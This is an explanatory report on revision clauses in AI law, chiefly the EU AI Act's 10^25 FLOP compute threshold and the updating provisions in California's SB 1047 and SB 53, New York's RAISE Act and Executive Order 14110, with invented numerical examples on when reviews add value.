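# Capability-triggered revision clauses in AI law and whether they work

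## What a capability-triggered revision clause is and what it would mean for one to work

A capability-triggered revision clause requires or permits officials to review or change a rule when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability, or of a stand-in for capability such as the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains one in Article 51, which covers general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks and that run chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The article also requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to amend that number "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art.

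Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, though only roughly, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

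A fixed numerical threshold of this kind goes out of date. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in a response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy because they expect any threshold to become obsolete by default. The threshold may cover too much if large models turn out to pose few risks, or too little if better algorithms let smaller models below it do dangerous things. Both can happen at once, in which case raising or lowering the threshold makes one of the errors worse.

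The EU's 10^25 threshold is already in dispute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act later that year, but the threshold has not changed.

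### The parts of a clause

A clause of this kind has six parts. The first is the indicator, the quantity on which the clause depends, such as training compute or a test result. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also lists the context in which people use a model. The second is the threshold, the value of the indicator at which a legal consequence follows. The third and fourth are whoever measures the indicator and whoever decides that the measurement counts, who may be the same. The fifth is the consequence, which can be a review, a new number or a new duty. The sixth is the default, which determines whether the rule lapses, continues unchanged, tightens or loosens if nobody acts.

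The trigger is the event that sets off a review or a change. It can be an indicator crossing a threshold, a date arriving, or an authority making a finding. A trigger fires when its condition is met and an authority officially recognises this. If a legislature or government then cancels or postpones the consequence, that is called an override.

The AI Act has two sets of these parts, one for deciding which models the extra duties cover and one for reopening that decision. Developers do the measuring for the first. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, they have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition or they know that it will, and they can argue that the model is an exception. For the second, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, continuously monitors technical and industrial developments, according to a Commission question-and-answer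 page.

| Part | Deciding which models the duties cover | Reopening the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute of one model | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | No figure; "when necessary" |
| Who measures | The model's developer | The AI Office |
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
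| Consequence | Extra duties for that developer | A different number, or additional indicators, for everyone |
| Default | The duties apply unless the developer makes its case | 10^25 stays |

So passing the figure of 10^25 does not trigger a revision of the rule. A hundred models could pass it, each bringing duties to its own developer, and the Commission would still have to amend the rule only when an amendment became necessary, which the article does not define with a number. A stricter capability trigger would put a number in the revision clause too. For example, a hypothetical clause could require the regulator to reconsider its testing rules within six months if any model completes, unaided, software work that would take a skilled engineer three months.

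A law can also have a coverage threshold without a revision clause. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a compute threshold, but Arnold and Bernardo point out that its final draft left out any updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends both a threshold to filter for closer scrutiny and a separate mechanism for updating it.

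Who can change a numerical threshold depends on where the drafters put it. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that in the United States, Congress can amend a definition in a statute and an agency can amend one in its own regulations. In the EU, most changes to the AI Act need the full legislative procedure, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the compute threshold among the parts that the Commission can amend itself. It would do so through a delegated act, which can be vetoed by Parliament or by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Under Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, those two bodies have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless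 Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

### Four instruments that look alike

Lawmakers can make a rule provisional in several ways. One is a sunset clause, which ends a law or a public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes these clauses as one way the British Parliament reviews counter-terrorism law. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* includes an early American example, the Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain criticism of the government a crime and expired under its own terms on 3 March 1801.

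A mandatory review is a legal duty to re-examine a rule, by a date or after an event, without a duty to change it. The British government adopted a dated version in March 2011, under which ministers would have to publish a review of a regulation within five years of its coming into force. The review would cover whether the regulation had met its objectives, was still needed and could be improved. The ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2011) distinguishes this duty from sunsetting. Ministers might need to renew a regulation that also had a sunset clause to keep it in force, but a missed review would leave a regulation without one unchanged. This difference in default is the main reason to treat the two instruments separately.

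A condition-based trigger takes effect when a specified condition is met rather than on a set date. For example, a budget law might order spending cuts once the forecast deficit passes a set figure. A pure capability-triggered revision clause works this way, but AI laws often pair such clauses with dated reviews or use a date instead.

Adaptive licensing applies to one product at a time. A regulator grants permission based on early evidence, requires the holder to supply more evidence later, and then revisits the permission. A medicines agency does this when it approves a cancer drug because tumours shrank in a small trial, but requires a further trial to find out whether patients live longer. The company that wants to keep selling must produce the new evidence, whereas in a mandatory review that duty usually falls on the state.

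A monitoring clause, as the European Court of Auditors defines it, obliges the Commission or member states to monitor how a law works in practice. It may supply the facts for a review, but it does not by itself start one.

### Five steps

Whether a clause "works" is too coarse a question to answer directly, because the clause can fail at several points for quite different reasons. Five things have to happen:

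1. The condition comes true: AI, or the stand-in for it, reaches the stated level, or the date arrives.
2. Somebody with authority recognises this.
3. The responsible body holds the review on time.
4. The rule changes.
5. The change serves the law's stated purpose.

The trigger has fired once steps 1 and 2 are complete. An override usually undermines the clause at step 4. According to Bertuzzi, the EU's compute clause was stuck at step 2 by April 2026 because experts and governments thought the compute threshold was outdated, but the body with the power to act had not adopted that view.

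The chance of getting through all five is a product:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Here P(2 | 1) means the probability of step 2 given that step 1 has happened, and so on. In an invented example of 100 clauses, the condition comes true for 80. Authorities recognise this in 60 of the 80 cases (75%), hold a timely review in 48 of the 60 (80%), change the rule in 36 of the 48 (75%), and make a change that serves the law's purpose in 27 of the 36 (75%). Each step succeeds at least 75% of the time, but only 27 of the 100 clauses complete all five. Even if every review took place on time and the other rates stayed the same, the total would rise only to about 34.

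Each step's rate has to be calculated only from cases that passed the earlier steps, because the steps are not independent. An agency with enough staff and political backing to recognise that a threshold is out of date is also more likely to hold its review on time, so reviews may be on time far more often in recognised cases than in general. For the same reason, multiplying a recognition rate from drug law by a punctuality rate from environmental law does not give a valid forecast for AI.

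Some of the 73 clauses that fell short were not defective. In 20 cases the condition was never met, and the clause failed only if AI reached the stated level in a way the indicator missed. Another 12 clauses led to a timely review that ended in "no change". Suppose, again as an invented figure, that the reviewers were right in 8 of those 12 because the existing rule was still effective. Then, of the 80 clauses whose condition was met, 35 worked.

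Compute thresholds could easily produce reviews of this sort, since there are reasons both to lower and to raise them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, gives better algorithms as a reason to lower the number. Its reasons to raise it are society's growing ability to cope with a given capability and the limited number of models that a regulator has the staff to assess. A review that weighed these and left the number unchanged might be correct. It would differ from neglect because the reviewers would have looked at the evidence and could publish their reasons.

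Step 5 is the hardest to judge, and judging it requires a settled purpose. The European Commission says updates should ensure that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold could instead catch every model at a given level of capability, however many there are. The same evidence could justify opposite amendments under these two purposes. According to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, while the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. If both rates held for eighteen months, a threshold for a fixed level of capability would have to fall fourfold, to 2.5 × 10^24, while one for the most advanced models would have to rise eight- to elevenfold, to about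 10^26.

Erben and colleagues prefer to raise the threshold as the leading models advance. They recommend reviewing it twice a year and setting it at 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A single increase would probably not keep the number of models above the threshold that low for long. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Parliament and Council can also take up to six months over a delegated act, so an amendment from one half-yearly review might still be pending when the next began.

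A higher threshold would also relieve many developers of their duties, so raising it could be a result of capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An industry's support for a change does not prove capture. Erben and colleagues argue for the higher number because assessors' time is scarce, which is a public-interest reason even if companies also benefit. To judge whether a change results from capture, one needs to know who pushed for it and whether it fits the law's purpose. Arnold and Bernardo propose that legislators write that purpose into the clause, partly to stop an agency from extending the law to ordinary chatbots.

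### Why so much of the evidence comes from other fields

AI law has very little history to test. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold in force anywhere came with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The EU's Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 112* page, as it stood in April 2026, gives a deadline of 2 August 2029 for the Act's first general evaluation and calls for a proposal to amend the law only "where appropriate". It is too early to judge whether such reviews happen on time.

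Sunset laws, budget triggers, scheduled environmental reviews and conditional drug approvals have produced decades of results, but these are more useful for judging some of the five steps than others. Whether an agency reviews a rule on time depends on its deadlines, its staff and the attention of politicians, and the same is true of an AI regulator. For example, a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also cites, found that federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to keep to. The results are less useful for judging whether a regulator can recognise that a model has reached some level of capability. Accountants can calculate a deficit and researchers can count deaths in a drug trial, but there is no standard method for evaluating what an AI model can do.

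## The revision clauses in AI laws and proposals

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted at least one clause requiring officials to reconsider what their AI law covers. A vetoed Californian bill and a revoked presidential order contained others, and the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed a different kind of condition in November 2026. The enacted clauses depend on dates or on an official's judgement that a change is necessary, not on AI reaching a stated level of capability. Under all of them, the existing rule continues if nobody acts.

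### The EU AI Act

A general-purpose model falls under the EU AI Act's stricter duties if it has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The recital calls this an "initial threshold", to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks. The longer the Commission leaves it unchanged, the further a model can be behind the leaders and still be presumed to be among the most capable.

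The Commission can correct this by delegated act under Article 51(3), but the article sets no deadline for considering whether a change is necessary.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact equal those of models above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should weigh, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer can later ask for a reassessment. Designation is the closest thing in the Act to a capability trigger, because an official finding about what a model can do gives its developer new duties. But the finding applies only to that developer and doesn't change the rule. To change the criteria, the Commission must adopt a delegated act under Article 52(4), and it again decides when to do so.

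Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use by delegated act if it falls within an area already listed and poses at least as much risk as the existing uses. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce overall protection. A system's autonomy is one of many factors in assessing risk. Adding a wholly new area requires an ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council.

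Article 112 supplies a calendar. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the Commission must:

- assess every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending;
- report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on new areas for the high-risk list, on the transparency rules and on supervision;
- evaluate by the same date in 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources;
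- evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that;
- assess enforcement by 2 August 2031.

The first scheduled review that must cover the compute threshold is the general evaluation, five years after the Act entered into force. The schedule does not list the threshold by name, and neither the yearly assessment nor the method for judging levels of risk that Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop covers it. If the compute used to train frontier models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would rise by a factor of 1,000 to 3,000 in those five years.

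The Commission's power to issue delegated acts has its own timetable in Article 97. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, restated this timetable without changing Articles 7, 51 or 112. The Commission must report on the power around the start of November 2028, nine months before the current five-year period ends. Parliament and the Council each have until around the start of May 2029 to block the automatic renewal.

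The Act's first general evaluation is not due until three months after that, so Parliament and the Council may have to decide whether the Commission keeps its power over the threshold before they see a full study of how the Act has worked. They can also revoke the power at any time. Without it, the threshold would stay at 10^25 unless an ordinary amendment changed it. If the power expired, the yearly assessment of high-risk uses would also stop, because Article 112 ties it to the same period.

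### California

California's legislators went through three versions of an updating clause in two years, and each gave officials less power than the one before.

The strongest revision clause was in the vetoed SB 1047. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating two compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated, would have had to approve each change. If the agency missed the deadline, the old numbers would have stayed in force until it acted. The previous section repeated Arnold and Bernardo's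 statement that the bill's final draft contained no updating beyond an inflation adjustment, which is wrong about these thresholds.

The agency also had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Evidence about dangerous capabilities would thus have influenced the compute threshold. But the bill covered a newly trained model only if the training had also cost more than $100 million, and, as Inside Global Tech pointed out, the agency could not adjust that amount, which rose only with inflation. (This inflation adjustment is probably the one Arnold and Bernardo had in mind.) The agency therefore could not have covered a dangerous model trained from scratch for $60 million by lowering the compute threshold.

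The agency also could not have replaced compute with another indicator, because the bill required the updated definition to contain the two compute thresholds. An early draft was broader. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1047*, it covered models above 10^26 operations and also had an alternative test based on what one could reasonably expect of a model. The final text omitted that test.

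In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom called adaptability "critical" and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 targeted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the successor bill, reproduces the message. Annual updates to the compute thresholds would have only partly met Newsom's objection, because of the $100 million floor. The expert group he then appointed recommended that lawmakers provide for changing the metrics as well as the threshold numbers. It cited as examples the EU's Annex XIII and the EU's scientific panel, which can alert regulators to a risky model that the thresholds miss.

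The July 2025 version of SB 53 allowed the state's Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the same committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The Attorney General could choose whether to update the definition, whereas SB 1047 would have required its agency to make updates. If the Attorney General adopted nothing, the statutory threshold of 10^26 stayed. The new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that smaller or less advanced developers might also create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, but could not regulate those developers without a new law. This is the clearest case in the American texts of a finding about danger, rather than a date, creating a duty to reopen the law.

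By September, legislators had removed the Attorney General's power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee's list also includes dropping the independent audits planned from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The enacted law addresses smaller developers only in a legislative finding that they may pose significant risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

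The enacted text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, any changes needed in how the law defines a frontier model, the companies that develop such models, and the large developers among them that have extra duties. The state's register of agency reports gives no end date for this duty in its entry for *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the Legislature can adopt an update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

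The department can propose criteria based on capability instead of compute or revenue, according to the committee's September analysis. This would be difficult, however, because under the statute the department should aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. A developer can plan a training run's compute in advance, but can test what a model does only once the model exists. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes, so a compute threshold in a future federal law could become California's too.

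### New York and the federal order

New York's law has similar thresholds and a similar clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

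The final version of New York's RAISE Act copies California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must report to the governor and legislature on safety incidents and include any recommended updates to the Act. The office can also make rules to implement the law, including additional reporting requirements. Changes to the Act itself still need a legislative vote, but the office could respond to a worrying new capability by requiring more information from developers without one, which California's Department of Technology cannot do.

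The federal government briefly had a more flexible arrangement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary was then to update those conditions regularly, as needed, without a vote in Congress or approval by a board. But a president could cancel the whole arrangement by signature, as President Trump did in January 2025.

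South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also lets the executive set the compute threshold above which systems face safety duties. The government sets it by presidential decree, so it can change the threshold without amending the law.

### Proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a condition that depends more directly on capability. It outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own, more capable successors), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause, but the legislation would let the government block risky training and would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the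 next one.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, so the legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that other companies have received the package coolly.

In this proposal, a jump in capability from one model to the next starts the waiting period, whatever the date. The proposal restricts developers and does not reopen the law, so it is not a revision clause. It requires the developer to stop and wait, whereas the enacted clauses let a developer carry on while officials decide whether the rule is out of date.

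Much then depends on who decides that a model is "much stronger". A company that made this decision itself would have a reason to call its new model only somewhat stronger. A public body would need access to the model before the company used it for AI research. Outside testers and embedded evaluators could provide that access, so the five elements depend on each other.

The EU already requires some of what Amodei wants. The AI Act's testing and reporting duties have applied to the most capable models since August 2025, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* when discussing Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September. None of them requires a waiting period between models.

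At least one bill in Congress also has a capability condition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and prepare options for government oversight in case superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seemed likely to arise. Because the condition depends on a forecast, officials could act before the capability existed, but they could also argue about the forecast indefinitely.

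Arnold and Bernardo give the most detailed drafting advice, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI. They expect three objections to any updating clause: that changes will surprise companies, that an agency will extend the law beyond its purpose, and that the agency will lack the necessary expertise. To limit surprise, they recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with fixed procedures and public notice. To prevent overreach, they suggest a purpose clause, which could, for example, restrict updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a named harm. They say the agency should have enough staff, data and expert advice, and should be able to make quick changes between scheduled reviews. They would also pair compute with capability tests, using compute as the first filter because it is easier to measure.

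By this standard, SB 53 has much of the right procedure, including a yearly review, a stated purpose, a list of considerations and a requirement to consult. But it lacks a body that can make the update and a way to act quickly between reviews. Under the EU's compute clause, the Commission can act at any time, subject to a veto, but has no schedule for considering whether it should. SB 1047 combined a schedule with power to act, and is the only one of these texts that would have required an agency to issue new thresholds every year.

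### Whether capability triggers any of them

The table below covers nine revision clauses from the EU and the United States, including one draft, one vetoed bill and one revoked order. It leaves out Amodei's waiting period and the EU's designation of individual models, because neither changes the rule.

| Clause | Trigger | Indicator | Who measures | Who decides | Consequence | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
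| EU, Article 51(3) | Discretion ("when necessary") | Technological developments | AI Office | Commission, subject to veto | New threshold or added indicators | 10^25 stays |
| EU, Article 52(4) | Discretion | None specified | Commission | Commission, subject to veto | New criteria for designating models | Criteria stay |
| EU, Articles 7 and 112(1) | Date (yearly), then discretion | Risk compared with uses already listed | Commission | Commission, subject to veto | High-risk uses added or removed | List stays |
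| EU, Article 112(3) | Date (2 August 2029, then every four years) | How the Act has worked | Commission | Parliament and Council | Report, with a proposal "where appropriate" | Act stays |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Date (yearly from 2027) | Technology, research, standards, compute of dangerous models | Government Operations Agency | The agency, with its board's approval | New compute thresholds | Old thresholds stay |
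| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Date (yearly from 2027) | Technology, research, standards | Attorney General | Attorney General | New definition of "large developer" | 10^26 stays |
| SB 53, enacted | Date (yearly from 2027) | Technology, research, standards | Department of Technology | Legislature | Recommendations | Definitions stay |
| New York RAISE Act | Date (from January 2028) | None specified; the report covers safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature and governor | Recommendations | Act stays |
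| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Discretion ("as needed") | None specified | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | New conditions for reporting | 10^26 stays |

A date triggers six of the nine clauses in the table, and an official's discretion triggers the other three. None is triggered by a model passing a test or reaching a stated level of performance, or even by a set number of models passing the compute threshold, although officials could count those models fairly easily. Strictly speaking, then, none of the clauses is capability-triggered. They qualify only in the looser sense that officials are supposed to consider how the technology has changed.

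Under all nine clauses, the existing rule also stays in place if the responsible body does nothing or the legislature ignores its advice. No clause makes a threshold expire, tighten or loosen automatically, so a reviewer faces no penalty under the clause for an overdue review, and anyone who prefers the current rule benefits from delay.

None of the American clauses that gave officials the power to change the thresholds has survived. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators removed the Attorney General's power from SB 53, and Trump revoked the executive order. The two state clauses that became law provide only for recommendations on the thresholds. Three cases that ended for different reasons do not establish a rule, but they suggest that a power to update thresholds is politically harder to keep than a duty to report.

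The count understates the role of capability in one respect, because an official with discretion can act in response to what a model has done. Under Article 51, for example, the Commission could lower its threshold after a model trained with less compute had helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack, though the law would not require it to.

California's system has explicit capability thresholds, but developers write them. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and any criteria that trigger an update of the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company could thus commit to new precautions once a model can give expert-level help with a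 biological weapon, but it could also rewrite that threshold later, as long as it explained why. When a model crosses such a threshold, the company's framework comes up for revision, but the statute does not come up for review until the Department of Technology's next yearly report.

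## Why lawmakers write such clauses and why theory expects many to fail

Legislators who regulate a new technology have to act before they know what it will do. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but cannot tell what changes are needed. By the time the harm is plain, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A revision clause is one way to act early, because it lets legislators pass a rule on the evidence they have and arrange in advance to correct it.

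Lawmakers could also wait for better evidence and then amend the law, but legislatures often fail to do so. *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin, 2017) uses "policy drift" for policies that stay in place after conditions have changed enough to justify updating them. The US Congress can take up only a few subjects at a time, and a bill can fail at many stages. When Congress reformed Social Security, the public pension system, in 1983, most projections showed it solvent for at least 75 years. By 2016 its trustees expected the money to run out in 2034, and Congress had not responded.

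In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues for making legislators vote again after some years, when they will know more and have a better chance of choosing well. The US Constitution does this for army funding, which it limits to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to keep debating whether to have a standing army. Gersen compares the method to staged financing, in which investors pay a start-up in instalments and can abandon it before each one. The option to abandon is worth most when the investors know little at the start. If the first decision was probably right, a second vote takes effort and gives opponents a chance to undo it.

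Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, partly because people tend to overreact to frightening news and a temporary law gives the fear time to fade. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that people also underreact to new risks, for instance because they care less about distant losses than immediate ones. A first law passed while people underreact would be too weak. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Gersen and Kysar probably disagree less about AI law, which is almost necessarily experimental, than about tax cuts.

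A provisional rule may also be easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, explain why both sides might accept a sunset clause. Opponents get another chance to defeat the law, at a time when stalemate will work in their favour. Supporters expect the law to do well, and expect the people who benefit from it to join the campaign for renewal. A conditional sunset, under which the law ends unless an evaluation finds it effective, may appeal even more, since each side can expect the evaluation to prove it right. (The evidence is mixed: in one Congress, bills with time limits passed more often, but Underhill and Ayres found no overall rise in public support in an experiment.)

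This last premise fits AI law poorly. A sunset clause limits how much opponents can lose, whereas a power to update a compute threshold can extend a rule to more companies. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's updating power from SB 53, among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, so in that case the clause seems to have made agreement harder to reach.

### A worked example

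Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that makes developers test their AI models before release. The future consists of two equal periods. If the danger is real, the rule brings a net benefit of $10 million in each period, and if it is not, the rule wastes $10 million in each. Legislators put the chance that the danger is real at 60%, and by the end of the first period everybody will know whether it is. These figures are invented.

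A permanent rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 million per period, or $4 million over two periods. With a $1 million review between the periods, officials keep the rule if the danger is real and repeal it if not. The second period is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = $5 million, and the total rises to $7 million. The extra $3 million is the value of the option to revise, which equals the $4 million expected loss that the review avoids minus its $1 million cost.

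If officials skip the review half the time, the result depends on what happens to the rule when they do.

| Arrangement | First period | Second period | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Review always held | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Review skipped half the time; rule then continues | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Review skipped half the time; rule then lapses | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The unreliable review still beats the permanent rule, but only because the example assumes that a skipped review costs nothing. Suppose companies put off $2 million worth of useful investment because they don't know what the review will bring, whether or not it takes place. A review that always happens is then worth $5 million, but one that officials skip half the time, leaving the rule in place, is worth $3.5 million, less than the permanent rule. The clause is worth having only if officials hold the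 review more than two-thirds of the time.

The reviewers also have to be accurate. If they reach the wrong answer 30% of the time, both when the danger is real and when it isn't, even a review that always takes place adds nothing, leaving aside the investment cost.

The value of a review also depends on the legislators' initial confidence. If they think the danger is 80% likely to be real, the permanent rule is worth $12 million, and a reliable review raises that only to $13 million. An unreliable review with a lapse as the default lowers it to $9.5 million, because a good rule would often lapse. Gersen makes this point about decisions that were probably right the first time.

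### What a review costs the people involved

In practice, officials have reasons to skip reviews, whereas in the example they skip them at random. A careful review benefits the public but brings little benefit to the officials who carry it out. An agency that reviews its own rule uses staff time to look for its mistakes. If it finds one, a US agency may have to publish a draft, answer comments, get through a White House review and defend the result in court, steps that Kamin says can slow the process to a crawl. If it finds none, it has spent part of its budget and the law stays the same.

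This argument can be taken too far. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), a study of three US agencies, examined 462 revisions to 183 original rules and found that agencies have various incentives to update rules even without a formal duty to review them. This finding weakens both the case for review duties and the case against them. In the example, the permanent rule was worth only $4 million because nobody ever revisited it. If officials would have held the same review a quarter of the time anyway, the rule would be worth $4.75 million, and a clause that produced a review half the time would add only $0.75 million.

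Kysar's strongest objection is that legislators can profit from renewal dates. Since the 1970s Congress has repeatedly renewed a package of temporary tax breaks known as extenders. When a staff member asked one member of Congress why the tax breaks were not permanent, the member answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist explained that with temporary provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote back asking for an extension and improvement instead.

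Kysar argues that renewing a tax break repeatedly can bring legislators more money than making it permanent because campaign finance law limits what they can accept at one time, so several small bargains can bring in more than one large one. Without those limits, the two approaches would bring in about the same over the long run. A tax break worth $1 million a year is worth $10 million today if it lasts forever and each year counts for 10% less than the year before, so a company might pay ten times as much for a permanent break as for a single year of it. Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent break, but this threat is weaker because repeal takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, while a temporary break expires without any action.

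Gersen sees an advantage in the same repeated meetings. Companies often know more than legislators about what a rule will do, and have reason to hide whatever hurts their case. If the companies must come back in three years, legislators can punish them then for misleading Congress the first time. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether legislators can check the companies' earlier statements by the time they return.

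Most AI revision clauses give legislators less leverage than a tax extender does, because the rule continues if nobody acts. Companies that dislike the rule can lobby at the review, but nobody stands to lose an expiring benefit. Drafters face a trade-off because the threat of expiry pressures legislators to act on time but also lets them seek political support in exchange for renewal.

Expiry dates also make it harder to plan, even when the law is renewed. General Electric warned investors in an annual report that a tax provision it relied on would end in 2008, although Congress had extended it each of the four previous times it was due to expire. An AI developer deciding whether to build a testing laboratory faces a similar problem if a review could change the required tests in two years. With a fixed date, the developer at least knows when the rule may change, but not how.

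### Dates, conditions and discretion

Suppose legislators expect AI to reach some worrying capability in four years and want officials to reconsider the rules when it does. They can set a date for the review, describe the condition that triggers it, or leave the timing to an official's judgement.

| Trigger | Capability arrives in two years | Capability arrives in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Date (four years) | The old rule stays for two years too long | Officials hold a review with little new evidence, and may not hold another in time |
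| Condition | The review starts in year two, if the indicator registers the change | The review waits until year eight, if the indicator gives no false alarm |
| Discretion | Officials can act in year two, but nothing makes them | Officials can wait, but nobody can easily tell waiting from neglect |

A date is simple to write and check. Kysar points out that the ideal date is when the law starts to do more harm than good, but legislators cannot know that date when they pass the law. In practice, Kysar (2019) observes in *Dynamic Legislation*, Congress often chooses dates to suit its budget rules or calendar.

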